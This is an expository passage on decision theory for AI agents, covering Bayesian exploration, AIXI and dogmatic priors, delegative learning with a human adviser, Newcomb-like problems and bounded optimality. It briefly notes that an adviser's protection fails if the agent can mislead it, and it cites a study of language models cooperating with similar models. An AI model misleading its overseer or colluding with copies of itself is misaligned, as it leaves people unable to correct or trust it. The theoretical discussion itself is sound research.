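The first pull of the unknown machine always costs 0.1 in expected winnings, but the player may learn that the machine is worth staying with. With three pulls left, a payout raises expected winnings from the remaining pulls by 0.167. This happens half the time, so the information is worth 0.083. With four pulls left, the information is worth 0.133, which is more than it costs. Exploration becomes worthwhile because the player has enough later pulls in which to use the result, and it requires no built-in preference for novelty.

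Having to learn still lowers a player's expected total. A player who knew the second machine's chance from the start would expect 2.72 from four pulls. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a Bayes-optimal agent as usually earning less at first than one that already knows its environment. It gives the example of a racing driver who has to brake a few times to find out how slippery a track is, which makes the first lap slower. A Bayes-optimal player can also stop exploring too soon. With four pulls, it gives up on the unknown machine after one failure, and in 16% of those cases the unknown machine is the better one.

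### AIXI, the limiting ideal

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter extended this kind of calculation to every environment that a computer program could simulate. His theoretical agent, AIXI, which he introduced in 2000, chooses its act at step k by the formula

a_k = arg max over a_k of Σ over e_k … max over a_m of Σ over e_m of (r_k + … + r_m) × Σ 2^(−ℓ(q))

Each percept e consists of an observation and a reward r, and m is the last step whose reward counts. As in the slot-machine calculation, the alternating maxima and sums pick the best act at each step and average over what might follow it. The final sum runs over every program q that would produce the percepts e_1 to e_m in response to the acts a_1 to a_m, and ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) explains the weights as a preference for simplicity. Each extra bit halves a program's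 weight, so a program 20 bits longer than another starts about a million times less probable. Programs that contradict the history so far drop out of the sum.

AIXI assumes that the environment is computable, that its prior is the right starting point, and that someone has specified a time horizon or discounting scheme. The usual treatment also assumes bounded rewards and finite sets of acts and percepts. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI is optimal in that no other agent has a higher expected reward under AIXI's prior, though others may do better in particular environments.

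No machine can run AIXI, because its formula requires the output of every program, and no general method can tell whether a program that has produced no output for a long time will eventually produce some. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* described AIXI as "limit-computable", meaning that an algorithm could produce successive guesses that eventually settle on the right answer, even if nobody could tell when they had. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that it does not meet even this standard. One obstacle is that two acts may have exactly the same value, and detecting an exact tie is harder than estimating either value. Another is that the usual definition of value over an infinite future depends on the environment never ending.

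Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal without this property would be useless as a guide to practical research. They restore the property by accepting any act whose value is within a small margin of the best and by defining value one step at a time. The modified agent is still far from practical. Planning over an unlimited future is undecidable even for a known environment with hidden states.

### Dependence on the prior

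A program's length depends on the choice of universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. For pure prediction, changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of errors. An agent that acts has no such guarantee, because its prior also affects which evidence it sees. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses this effect to construct a "dogmatic prior" for any computable policy, such as scrapping every part, by adding a hypothesis under which the first departure from that policy brings a reward of 0 forever.

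Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, scrapping earns 0.1 per step, and the best policy would earn 0.9. The agent gives 99% probability to the threatening hypothesis and 1% to an ordinary universal mixture of environments. Doing anything else has an expected value of at most 0.01, so the agent keeps scrapping. While it does, both hypotheses predict the same observations, so the 99% never falls. The agent would stop only if it came to expect less than about 0.01 from scrapping.

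An "indifference prior" scrambles the agent's actions with random bits throughout its finite lifetime, so the agent rates all policies as equally good. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a prior that stops AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limits on time and program length, from taking any action.

These priors are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call the Turing machines behind them unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural Turing machine. Requiring that a short program translate between the chosen machine and some reference machine only moves the problem to the choice of reference machine. Leike and Hutter also proved that in the class of all computable environments every policy is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere. This is because for any policy there is some environment that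 rewards it and punishes its rival. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory that depends on the choice of machine. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats the warning but reports that people still regard AIXI as a theoretical gold standard.

Bayesian agents do better in some narrower classes of environment. In "ergodic" environments, where the agent can always return to any state it has left, a sufficiently patient Bayes-optimal agent eventually performs as well as one that knew the environment. Over all computable environments, AIXI does not meet the corresponding standard, strong asymptotic optality, which requires an agent's expected future reward to approach the best available from its current situation. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, describe an agent that meets this standard to within any margin fixed in advance. It predicts the total reward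 that will follow each action without modelling the environment, and it acts at random with a small constant probability. The proof assumes a form of realizability, namely that the true pattern of rewards is among the agent's hypotheses.

### What practical planners do instead

A simple shortcut is to fix the current belief while planning and update it only after acting. *EUBRL* (2025) calls the resulting problem the "mean MDP". Planning this way removes the value of information entirely. In the slot-machine example, such a planner treats the unknown machine as paying half the time forever, so it never tries that machine, however many pulls remain. Looking a few steps ahead may not be enough either. A player who always planned three pulls ahead would value trying the unknown machine at 1.783 and staying with the known one at 1.8 every time, and so would stay with the known machine for a thousand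 pulls.

Thompson sampling, also called posterior sampling, draws one possible environment from the agent's belief and acts as if it were the true one. On the first pull it tries the unknown machine 40% of the time, because that is the probability that the machine's chance of paying out is above 0.6. Over four pulls it earns about 2.33, less than never exploring at all, partly because it may experiment on the last pull, when the information can no longer be used. It does much better over long runs, as its draws get closer to the true environment. Optimistic methods treat each option as being as good as the evidence plausibly allows, so they would also try the unknown machine with only one pull left. de Vries, He and colleagues (2026) note in *VariBASed* that such heuristics usually give up the true objective to keep the calculation manageable.

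Tree search stays closer to the ideal. One such method, Bayes-Adaptive Monte-Carlo Planning, draws an environment from the agent's belief, simulates a series of acts in it, and records the reward. It repeats this many times, concentrating on acts that have done well or that it has rarely tried, and then takes the act with the highest average reward. Hau and Abate adapted it to tasks such as reaching three places in order, by adding the agent's progress on the task to each hyper-state. On a slippery 10-by-10 grid, their agent learned that task in 75 training episodes and completed it 99.8% of the time. A method with no model of the environment took 125 episodes and reached 99.5%. Tree search without the record of progress succeeded 7.8% of the time after 75 episodes.

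These results do not show how much Bayesian planning itself helped, because the rival method lacked both a model and a belief. Reward design also mattered a great deal. Without extra rewards for intermediate progress, the agent's success rate after 75 episodes was 5.7%.

de Vries and colleagues trained a neural network to summarise the agent's belief and combined it with a planner that simulates many possible futures. More planning clearly helped in a small grid world with unknown rewards, but slightly reduced performance when the agent had to find the best point of an unknown function. The only rival method in their tests failed to learn, possibly because of poor tuning, so the experiments give little idea of how the approach compares with others.

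Summarizing a belief can also lose information about how its parts are related. Solinas and colleagues give the example of two cells that may each contain an object. If exactly one is occupied, each has a 50% chance of being occupied. The same is true if either both or neither are occupied, with equal probability. A planner that records only the average for each cell can't distinguish the two situations, although an act rewarded only when both cells are full is worthless in the first. Their planner, BETS, learns a summary that preserves such relationships. It is given the rules of its environment and has to infer only the current state, so its problem is easier than the Bayes-adaptive one.

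| Task | BETS, with search | Best rival planner |
|---|---|---|
| 15 rocks of unknown quality | 20.8 | 21.5 |
| 20 rocks of unknown quality | 15.0 | 11.3 |
| Finding one's position on a line, harder version | 13.0 | 14.4 |
| Pac-Man with hidden ghosts, large maze | 79.0 | 69.9 |

The learned summary helped most where the beliefs were complicated. On the line, where a mean and a spread describe the belief well, a simpler planner did better. BETS also needs training for each task, in a simulator that reveals the hidden state.

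### Mistakes nobody can undo

Strong asymptotic optimality compares an agent with the best it could do from its current situation. An agent that has just wrecked the press can meet that standard, because no other choice it could make afterwards would earn more. Leike and Hutter raise this objection to a weaker version of the standard. They add that the agent known to satisfy the weaker version must explore even when it expects exploring to lose a great deal of reward or be extremely dangerous.

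Regret compares an agent with a policy that knew the environment from the start, so it counts the damage from mistakes. But most regret guarantees assume that no mistake is permanent, either because the agent can always recover or because the environment resets after each episode. Without that assumption, such a guarantee may be impossible. Suppose a production line earns 6 per part, and its press has two unlabelled buttons. Pressing one before a part is made raises that part's value to 8. Pressing the other destroys the press, and the line earns nothing from then on. Each button is equally likely to be the dangerous one.

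Trying a button earns 4 per part on average, so the Bayes-optimal machine presses neither. It then earns 2 less per part than a machine that knew which button was right, and this shortfall never shrinks. The policy is sensible, since no other has lower Bayesian regret, but the machine can't learn which button is right without risking all its future earnings.

In Vanessa Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can hand some choices to an adviser. The adviser must never take an act that leads into a trap, and must have at least some minimum chance of taking a best act in each state. Her algorithm adds a safety check to Thompson sampling. The agent acts for itself when it has enough evidence that its chosen act is safe, and otherwise lets the adviser act and learns from the result. She proved that the algorithm's regret per step, including any loss from delegating, approaches zero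 as the horizon lengthens.

The adviser doesn't have to be very skilled. Suppose the adviser is an operator who never presses the dangerous button and presses the useful one only 1% of the time. If the machine hands over control until the operator has pressed the useful button once, it waits about 100 parts on average and loses about 200. Spread over a million parts, that is a loss of 0.0002 per part, whereas the operator alone would lose nearly 2 per part.

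Kosoy's proof covers finite numbers of hypotheses, states and acts, and it assumes that the true environment is among the hypotheses. The algorithm's settings also depend on how far ahead the agent is meant to plan. The demand on the adviser is the most serious limitation in practice, because an adviser no longer protects the agent if the adviser sometimes presses the dangerous button or if the agent can mislead the adviser.

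Simpler precautions reduce accidents without any such guarantee. Hau and Abate had their agent take its second choice of action whenever its model predicted that the first was too likely to break a safety rule immediately. Over 40 training episodes, violations fell from about 21.5 to 18.7, a difference only slightly larger than the variation they report for each figure. A model that is still learning can also fail to predict the accident that the precaution is meant to prevent.

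### Plans that a later self would abandon

The Bellman equation assumes that the agent will later choose the acts its plan relies on. An agent that maximizes expected utility, updates by Bayes's rule and discounts by the same factor at every step will do so, because when it reaches a later choice, it ranks the remaining options as it did when it made the plan. This property is called dynamic consistency.

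Other ways of discounting can make the machine change its plan even when it has learned nothing new. Suppose cleaning the tester costs 6 on the day and brings in 10 the day after, and the machine counts everything after today at half its value. Cleaning today is worth −6 + 5 = −1. Cleaning tomorrow is worth half of (−6 + 10), or 2. So the machine plans to clean tomorrow, but when tomorrow comes, cleaning that day is again worth −1. A machine that doesn't anticipate this change makes the same plan every day and never cleans.

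A machine that uses sophisticated choice predicts what it will do later and rules out plans it won't carry out. It predicts that it won't clean tomorrow, so its options are cleaning now for −1 or never cleaning for 0, and it never cleans. It would also pay up to 2 today for a timer that forced it to clean tomorrow. A machine that uses resolute choice plans to clean tomorrow and does so, even though by then it would prefer to wait, so it gains the 2 without buying a timer.

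Preferences that violate independence cause the same kind of conflict, as with the person who paid to move Yudkowsky's switch before the coin toss and again after it. Sophisticated choice would prevent the double payment, but it can still leave an agent worse off than sticking to a plan would, as it did the applicant who foresaw the dean's offers.

Gustafsson's objection to Thornley's rule about refused options also applies to resolute choice, but here too a designer can install the disposition anyway. The practical difficulty is deciding when the machine should reconsider its plan. A complete policy already covers every observation the designer foresaw, but a machine that discovers a fault outside its original list of possibilities should make a new plan. Sophisticated choice carries a different risk, since a machine that expects to change its mind has a reason to restrict its own later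 options, which the owner may want kept open. Where the owner's preferences allow it, a constant discount factor and ordinary expected utility are simpler than either approach, because the machine's later choices then agree with its plan unless something else in the world depends on its policy.

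## Deciding what a choice counts as changing

Suppose the supplier gets a copy of the inspection machine's program. Before packing a crate, the supplier can run the copy to find out how the machine will treat the parts, then choose which ones to send. Shipping a part still doesn't change that part, but how the machine chooses now affects which parts arrive. This is a Newcomb-like problem, in which something in the world depends on a prediction or copy of the agent's decision process. Decision theories that agree about the ordinary inspection line can disagree here.

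### What "if" means in the formula

The formula for expected utility uses P_A(o), the probability of outcome o if the agent does A. The main rival theories all use this formula and differ only in how they calculate P_A(o) (Yudkowsky and Soares, *Functional Decision Theory*, 2017).

- Evidential decision theory uses P(o | A), the ordinary probability of o given that the agent does A. The best act is the one that would be the best news.
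- Causal decision theory uses P(o | do(A)). The agent takes a model of what causes what, sets its own act to A, and recalculates only the things that the act affects. Everything else keeps its earlier probability.
- Functional decision theory uses P(o | do(F(x) = A)), where F is the function that the agent's decision process computes and x is what the agent has observed. The agent sets the function's output to A and recalculates everything that depends on that output, including predictions and copies.

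Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the last kind of dependence with two calculators on opposite sides of the world. Both give 7,336 as the sum of 6,288 and 1,048, although neither causes the other's answer. Yudkowsky and Soares think a good prediction matches a decision in the same way. A functional agent ignores correlations that are only coincidental, such as both calculators being pink.

In updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, the agent chooses the whole policy with the highest expected utility under the prior, then follows that policy whatever it observes. In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a conversation between researchers at MIRI and Open Philanthropy, Bensinger describes functional decision theory as an umbrella term for approaches like Dai's. His colleague Abram Demski thinks a functional theory doesn't have to be updateless.

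### Two boxes

The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent sees a closed box and a transparent box holding $1,000. It can take only the closed box or both boxes. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

| Choice | Closed box full | Closed box empty | Expected value given the choice |
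|---|---|---|---|
| Closed box only | $1,000,000 | $0 | $990,000 |
| Both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $11,000 |

The last column comes from conditioning on the act. An agent that takes only the closed box finds it full 99% of the time, so its expected payoff is 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000. An agent that takes both boxes finds the closed box full only 1% of the time, so its expected payoff is 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000. An evidential agent therefore takes one box, and would do so with any predictor who was right more than 50.05% of the time.

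A causal agent treats the contents of the box as fixed. If p is its probability that the box is full, taking only that box is worth $1,000,000p and taking both is worth $1,000,000p + $1,000, so taking both gains $1,000 whatever p is. A functional agent reaches the same two figures as the evidential agent, but for a different reason. When it imagines its decision function giving a different answer, it imagines the prediction changing too.

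Another case separates functional from evidential theory. A homeowner has heard a rumour of termites, which would cost $1,000,000. An honest and perfect predictor sends a letter demanding $1,000 only if there are no termites and the homeowner will pay, or there are termites and the homeowner won't. Given the letter, paying proves that the house is sound, so an evidential agent pays. But paying has no effect on termites. If 1% of houses have them, homeowners who would pay receive the letter in the other 99% of cases and lose an extra $990 on average. Causal and functional agents refuse. An evidential agent also refuses if it settles its policy before any letter arrives, because its policy is then no evidence about termites.

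Causal theory has trouble with another perfect predictor, Death, who will be waiting in whichever of two cities the agent visits. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the agent can buy a truly random coin for $1. Tossing it gives a 50% chance of escaping, which is worth $500,000 to an agent that values survival at $1,000,000. A causal agent declines. It treats Death's location as independent of its choice, so it calculates that going to the city where Death is less likely to be already gives it at least a 50% chance, even though it fully expects Death to find it. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020), a peer-reviewed defence of functional theory, presents further counterexamples to both older theories.

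### Choosing before looking

The supplier with the copied program shows why it can matter whether an agent chooses an act or a policy. Suppose the supplier has crates with defect rates of 1% and 60%, and labels them truthfully. It sends a 1% crate if the copy tests the parts when shown a 1% label, and a 60% crate otherwise.

A machine that receives a 1% crate earns 8.9 per part by shipping untested and 7.8 by testing. Causal and evidential machines that decide after reading the label both ship untested, because they already know the quality of the parts from the label. The copy does the same, so these machines receive only 60% crates, scrap everything and earn nothing. A machine with a fixed policy of testing 1% crates receives those crates and earns 7.8 per part.

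This has the same structure as the philosopher Derek Parfit's story of a hitchhiker dying in the desert. A driver who is good at detecting lies will take him to the city only if he will pay her $1,000 once he is safe. By then he gains nothing by paying, so a hitchhiker who decides at that point won't pay. The driver can tell this in advance and leaves him behind.

In both examples, agents that carry out the costly policy usually have the benefit in hand when they pay. Counterfactual mugging removes that reassurance. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, he gives the agent $10,000, but only if he predicts that it would have paid after tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

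0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950

After tails, paying loses $100, because the agent knows the coin did not land on the profitable side. An updateless agent pays anyway. Yudkowsky's earlier "timeless" theory does not, which is one reason functional and updateless theories replaced it. Demski presents this as the case that distinguishes agents that judge policies using everything they have learned from agents that judge them by the prior.

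The agent's choice then depends heavily on its prior. Suppose the predictor uses a distant digit of pi instead of a coin, and the agent has worked out the digit. To pay, the agent has to choose as if it didn't know the digit. Demski regards which prior to use, and how much knowledge to set aside, as a basic problem for updateless theory. He has at times thought the approach "doomed", though he still wanted an agent that would pay.

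### Which machine to build

*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) criticizes many theorists for defending an answer to Newcomb's problem without specifying how to measure performance. It proposes E(U(d)), the expected utility of using decision rule d in a stated model of the problem. This is the natural measure for a designer who acts before the predictor does, and it explains why someone sympathetic to causal decision theory, like Garfinkel, would still build an agent that takes one box.

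"Son-of-CDT" is a nickname for the decision procedure a causal agent would install if it could rewrite its own program. Suppose the agent rewrites itself on Tuesday and then faces Newcomb's problem with two predictors, one who copied its program on Monday and one who copies it on Wednesday. The new program takes one box from the Wednesday predictor because the rewrite affects her copy. The rewrite can't affect Monday's copy, so the program takes both boxes from that predictor, even if she foresaw the rewrite and left the opaque box empty because of it.

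Yudkowsky and Soares count this inconsistency over time against causal theory, because they expect a correct theory of rational choice to recommend its own use. They say that, as far as anyone knows, functional theory does so in problems that reward agents only for what they do. Some causal theorists, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept the inconsistency but deny that it is irrational.

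This dispute matters to a designer only when somebody made a relevant prediction before the designer chose the program. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, an online essay from July 2026, argues that people almost never face this situation, because nobody has been predicting them closely enough. The situation could arise more easily for machines, since anyone with an old version of a program can study it for as long as they like.

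### Objections to functional theory

The best-known objection in the philosopher Will MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* is a case called Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb in Left because she predicted that the agent would take Right. If she had predicted Left, she would have put nothing there. She makes one error in a trillion trillion predictions. Functional decision theory recommends taking Left, because an agent whose decision function produces that answer will almost always find the box empty and save $100.

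MacAskill thinks any plausible theory should satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent that is certain of the result of each act should choose the act with the best result. Taking Left violates this principle. The 2026 essay replies that the agent is keeping a commitment that was worth making. When the agent chooses a policy in advance, taking Right costs $100 almost every time, while taking Left carries a one in 10²⁴ chance of death, so Left is the better policy for anyone who values their life at less than $10²⁶.

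This explains why someone might choose the policy beforehand, but it gives the agent looking at the bomb no new reason to burn. The calculation also depends heavily on its assumptions. If there is even a one-in-a-million chance that somebody would plant a bomb regardless of any prediction, taking Right is the better policy for anyone who values their life above $100 million. A real machine that found the bomb should also doubt what it had been told about the predictor.

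MacAskill's other objections concern which predictions depend on the agent's decision function. A predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. She does not run anything like the agent's program, so functional theory seems to treat her success as only a correlation and recommend taking both boxes. Demski suggested accepting that result. MacAskill answers that the appeal of taking one box never depended on how the predictor worked. He adds that there is no sharp boundary between a statistical regularity and a simple predictor, yet the theory's advice has to switch at some point between them.

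He also doubts that there is always a fact about whether two machines run the same algorithm. A foreign calculator might print a minus sign only on the answers where an ordinary one doesn't. The two calculators compute the same function if a minus sign means "positive" in that country and different functions if it means "negative", and nothing inside either calculator determines which it means.

A designer can often avoid these questions by asking whether the prediction would change if the program were different. If the supplier judges machines only by their brand, rewriting one machine's program won't improve the crates it gets, so the machine should ship 1% parts untested. If the supplier makes its prediction by running the program, rewriting the program will improve the crates. This answers the designer's question but doesn't solve the problem for functional theory, which is supposed to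 apply to an agent that didn't choose its own program.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, makes a similar point in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He thinks it would be insane to refuse to pay a blackmailer $1 if paying prevents ruin and the victim will never face blackmail again. A functional agent may refuse because blackmailers tend to leave such agents alone. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, paying costs $1,000 and exposure costs $1,000,000, so their agent refuses as long as the blackmailer wrongly expects payment less than one time in 1,000. Schwarz answers that someone who is already being blackmailed can no longer choose to avoid it. He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

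Schwarz agrees that an engineer should consider which situations an agent's dispositions will lead it into. But he denies that this always favours functional agents, since someone might punish them for following their theory. Yudkowsky and Soares call such problems unfair. A commenter on *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* makes the same reply, arguing that for any theory, one can invent a world that punishes its followers. This is reasonable, but nobody has a precise definition of fairness. For example, a game that punishes anyone who acts like a particular functional agent depends only on behaviour, yet that agent always loses.

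Schwarz's case called Procreation is harder to dismiss. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional theory, so if the theory recommended against having children, he might not exist. He would rather exist miserably than not exist, so the theory recommends having children. An engineer designing the son would not install this rule, because nothing the engineer does now can affect the father. Son-of-CDT ignores Monday's predictor for the same reason.

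Schwarz would instead build a causal agent with different utilities, such as one proud enough to refuse blackmail. On the inspection line, the designer could give the machine a bonus of 2 for every test. Testing a 1% crate would then score 9.8, compared with 8.9 for shipping it untested, so the machine would test, and the supplier would send good crates. But the machine would also test 1% crates from suppliers who predict nothing, wasting about 1.1 per part.

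MacAskill prefers a view he calls Global CDT, which the 2026 essay summarizes as judging acts, dispositions and rules separately by what they cause. On this view, taking both boxes can be the right act for someone with the wrong disposition. The essay argues that the view fails in the version of counterfactual mugging with a predetermined result if the agent learns the result before forming any disposition about such cases.

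### Supposing that a program does something else

The people who proposed functional theory acknowledge a technical gap in it. If a program is deterministic and its output is "ship", then "the output is 'scrap'" is mathematically false. To compare the two acts, the agent has to work out what would follow if that false statement were true. Schwarz points out that in ordinary logic everything follows from a mathematical falsehood, including that the closed box contains a round square.

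The problem arises even when nobody is predicting the agent. A standard example is the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent has to choose between $5 and $10. Demski and Scott Garrabrant discuss it in *Embedded Agency* (2019) and describe the difficulty as one of cutting a "you-shaped piece" out of the world, so that the rest becomes a function of what the agent does.

The inspection machine can face the same problem with a part it knows to be good. Shipping the part is worth 10 and scrapping it is worth 0. Suppose the machine knows its own program, which searches for proofs about the value of each act. The machine scraps the part if it finds a proof of a statement that gives scrapping the higher value, and otherwise ships the part. Let S be the statement "if the machine scraps the part, it gets 0, and if it ships the part, it gets −100".

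1. Suppose there is a proof of S that the search will reach.
2. The machine finds the proof. Since 0 is more than −100, it scraps the part.
3. The first half of S is then true, because scrapping does bring 0. The second half is also true, because in ordinary logic an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first clause is false, and the machine does not ship.
4. So if S has such a proof, S is true. The machine's proof system can carry out this reasoning itself.
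5. By Löb's theorem, a proof system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S.
6. Given enough time, the machine finds that proof and scraps a good part.

Logicians call such a proof spurious, although every step is valid. S is true only because the machine never ships the part. The mistake is in the design, which uses the "if" of logic to decide what would happen if the machine acted differently.

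Using probabilities does not remove the difficulty. A standard Bayesian agent is certain of every logical truth, so if it knows its own program, it should know its own act. Probabilities conditional on any act it is certain not to perform are then undefined. Adding a small chance of error can make matters worse. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an evidential agent choosing between $1 and $100. It believes that it always takes the $1 unless a cosmic ray interferes with its brain, in which case it will need a $1,000 check-up. Taking the $100 would therefore be evidence of a net loss of $900, so the agent takes the $1, as it believed it would.

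A functional agent avoids both traps if it has a correct diagram of what depends on its decision function. Nobody knows how to construct that diagram in general, and Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Exact copies seem easy to include, but most predictors, voters and business partners resemble an agent only roughly. When Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy asked how many extra votes a person should count as controlling, Demski suggested using the correlation between the decisions after forgetting "some" relevant information. He called the forgetting step ad hoc.

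### What learners do when something predicts them

Many machines learn which acts pay without being given any theory of "if". Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), studied algorithms that estimate the value of each act from experience, mostly choose the act with the highest estimate, and sometimes try the others. Their predictor knows the learner's policy but not the outcome of its random choices. In their version of Newcomb's problem, if p is the probability that the learner takes one box, the average rewards are

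One box: 10p

Both boxes: 10p + 5

Taking both boxes always looks better by 5, so a learner that keeps experimenting moves toward taking both. But a policy that takes one box with probability p earns 5 + 5p on average, which falls from 10 for always taking one box to 5 for always taking both. The learner therefore ends up with the worst available policy, even though it correctly compares the acts under its current policy.

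Bell and colleagues proved a general version of this result. If such a learner's estimates become accurate and its policy settles, the final policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every act it uses is optimal given that policy. The best policy may not be ratifiable. In the environments they studied, a ratifiable policy always exists if rewards and transitions vary continuously with the policy, but some learners never settle on one. For instance, a learner that always favours one act can't settle when Death goes wherever that act leads. In a variant where the best policy is to visit one city two-thirds of the time, a learner that randomized more smoothly often found that policy if it reduced its randomness slowly enough.

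The result depends on what the predictor can foresee. If she also predicts the learner's random experiments, the learner usually finds the box full when it tries taking only one, and so learns that one box pays more. This fits the findings of *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), in which basic learners settled on the acts with the highest expected utility in a version of Newcomb's problem. Demski similarly expects evidential learners to learn to take one box if the predictor knows their act better than they do, and to take both otherwise.

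Schwarz thinks situations like Newcomb's problem practically never arise, but Bell and colleagues consider them common for AI systems. For example, drivers who know that a type of self-driving car is cautious may cut in front of it. Trying a cautious style on randomly chosen days would not reveal this effect, because other drivers respond to the car's reputation and not to its style that day. Bell and colleagues say that estimating the value of whole policies instead of single acts avoids the problem in principle, but they leave open whether it is practical.

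Oesterheld (2019) studied agents that maximize a score that an overseer assigns based on expected utility. Both the agent's decision theory and the overseer's can then shape the agent's behaviour. Suppose the overseer scores the choice in Newcomb's problem without looking in the closed box. A causal overseer scores taking both boxes $1,000 higher than taking one, while an evidential overseer gives taking one box the higher score. The agent therefore follows the overseer's theory, whatever its own theory is. If the overseer instead counts the money afterward, the score depends on what was in the box, and the agent's choice depends on its own theory. A designer who chooses a decision theory for the agent may therefore have to choose one for its overseer as well.

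Language models add another complication because their training text discusses these problems. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that signals of similarity can lead models to cooperate. An evidential or functional agent has a reason to cooperate with a close copy, since the copy will probably do the same. But a model might also cooperate because it favours partners like itself, or because its training text describes cooperation approvingly, so cooperation alone doesn't show which decision theory it follows.

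One of the study's measures of similarity is how often two models choose the same answers to multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems. Some questions test understanding, such as whether someone about to face transparent boxes should wear a sleep mask. Others ask for a view, such as whether exact copies should cooperate. Two models that answered at random would agree about 34% of the time, so 60% agreement would be about two-fifths of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Even two models that agreed on every question might choose differently in a real exchange, where they would have to recognize without prompting that their choices were linked.

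## Allowing for the cost of thinking

The rival decision theories disagree about which act is best, but all of them leave out the time it takes to find that act. When items arrive on a moving belt, a slow method that makes good choices can earn less than a quick method that makes decent ones.

### Why no machine can run the ideal

A perfectly rational agent would need a probability for every way the world might be. *Bounded Rationality* gives the example of a robot that tracks only 50 yes-or-no facts. These can combine in 2⁵⁰ ways, more than a million billion. In general the robot would have to store a probability and a utility for each combination, and revise the probabilities after every observation. Belief nets shrink the problem, but even then exact updating and planning usually take too long.

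An agent can also have all the information it needs but lack the time to use it. Suppose someone offers a person £100 to find the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. The answer, 181 and 457, follows from arithmetic the person already knows, so an ideal agent would give it at once, but most people would run out of time. Similarly, Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913 that in chess either one player can force a win or both can force a draw. Two ideal players would know which before the first move, so if they cared only about winning, they would have no reason to play.

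### Four targets for a designer

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), distinguish four properties that a designer might aim for.

- Perfect rationality: at every moment, the agent does whatever maximizes expected utility given what it has perceived so far.
- Calculative rationality: the agent eventually produces the act that would have been best when it started calculating.
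- Metalevel rationality: for each decision, the agent uses the best combination of calculations and act, allowing for the time the calculations take.
- Bounded optimality: the agent runs the program that does best on its hardware in its environments.

Perfect rationality is impossible in any nontrivial environment because calculating takes time. Calculative rationality is achievable but often useless. A chess program with this property would eventually find the right move, but might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. On the inspection line, an equivalent machine might not work out what to do with a part until an hour after it had gone past.

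Metalevel rationality accounts for the time spent on calculations, but not for the time spent choosing which calculations to do. That choice is often harder than the original problem.

### The best program for the machine

Bounded optimality avoids these difficulties by comparing whole programs. Let M be the hardware, L_M the finite set of programs it can run, and p(E) the probability of each environment E. V(l, M, E) is the utility, by the designer's standard, of everything that happens when M runs program l in E. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program

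l_opt = arg max over l in L_M of Σ p(E) × V(l, M, E)

where the sum runs over the environments. Some program in L_M must have the highest value, because the set is finite, and by definition the machine can run it. Like the lookup machine, the program doesn't have to calculate any utilities.

Suppose the designer can install one of two programs on the inspection machine. Program A tests each part and follows the best policy from the original table. It takes 1 second and earns 6.1 per part. Program B runs the same test and then spends another second studying a scan that reveals the part's true condition. It ships every good part and scraps every defective one, so it earns 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 per part. The machine scraps any part it doesn't reach.

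At 60 parts a minute, program A handles every part and earns 366 a minute. Program B handles only 30 and earns 240. At 30 parts a minute both programs keep up, so A earns 183 and B earns 240. Program A is better above about 39 parts a minute. With a processor twice as fast, B would be better even at 60 parts a minute, because it could handle them all and earn 480.

The designer may not know how fast the belt will run. If 30 and 60 parts a minute are equally likely, A earns 274.5 on average and B still earns 240. The designer should install B only if the probability of the slower speed is above about 69%.

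Russell and Subramanian compare programs instead of single decisions because designers control programs, and because a standard for single decisions can require something no program can do. When a machine inspects parts on a fast conveyor belt, a few odd-looking parts might be worth a second look, while most are not. A designer who judged each decision separately would want the machine to look again at exactly those few parts, but identifying them also takes time. A comparison of whole programs includes that time.

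Limited memory can even help agents cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither does. When ideal players play a fixed number of rounds, the only equilibrium is for both to betray in every round. An equilibrium is a pattern of play in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Neyman proved that mostly cooperative play can also be an equilibrium if each player is a simple machine whose memory is small enough compared with the number of rounds.

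### Sorting mail before the next letter arrives

The general definition gives no method for finding the best program, but Russell and Subramanian found methods for a simple kind of machine that runs a list of ready-made procedures in order. Each procedure has a known running time and average quality. When time runs out or the list ends, the machine takes the action recommended by the best procedure it has completed.

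If the deadline is known in advance, the best program runs a single procedure, the best one that finishes in time. A single procedure is also best if each second of running time lowers the value of the result by a fixed amount. The designer should then choose the procedure with the highest quality after subtracting that loss.

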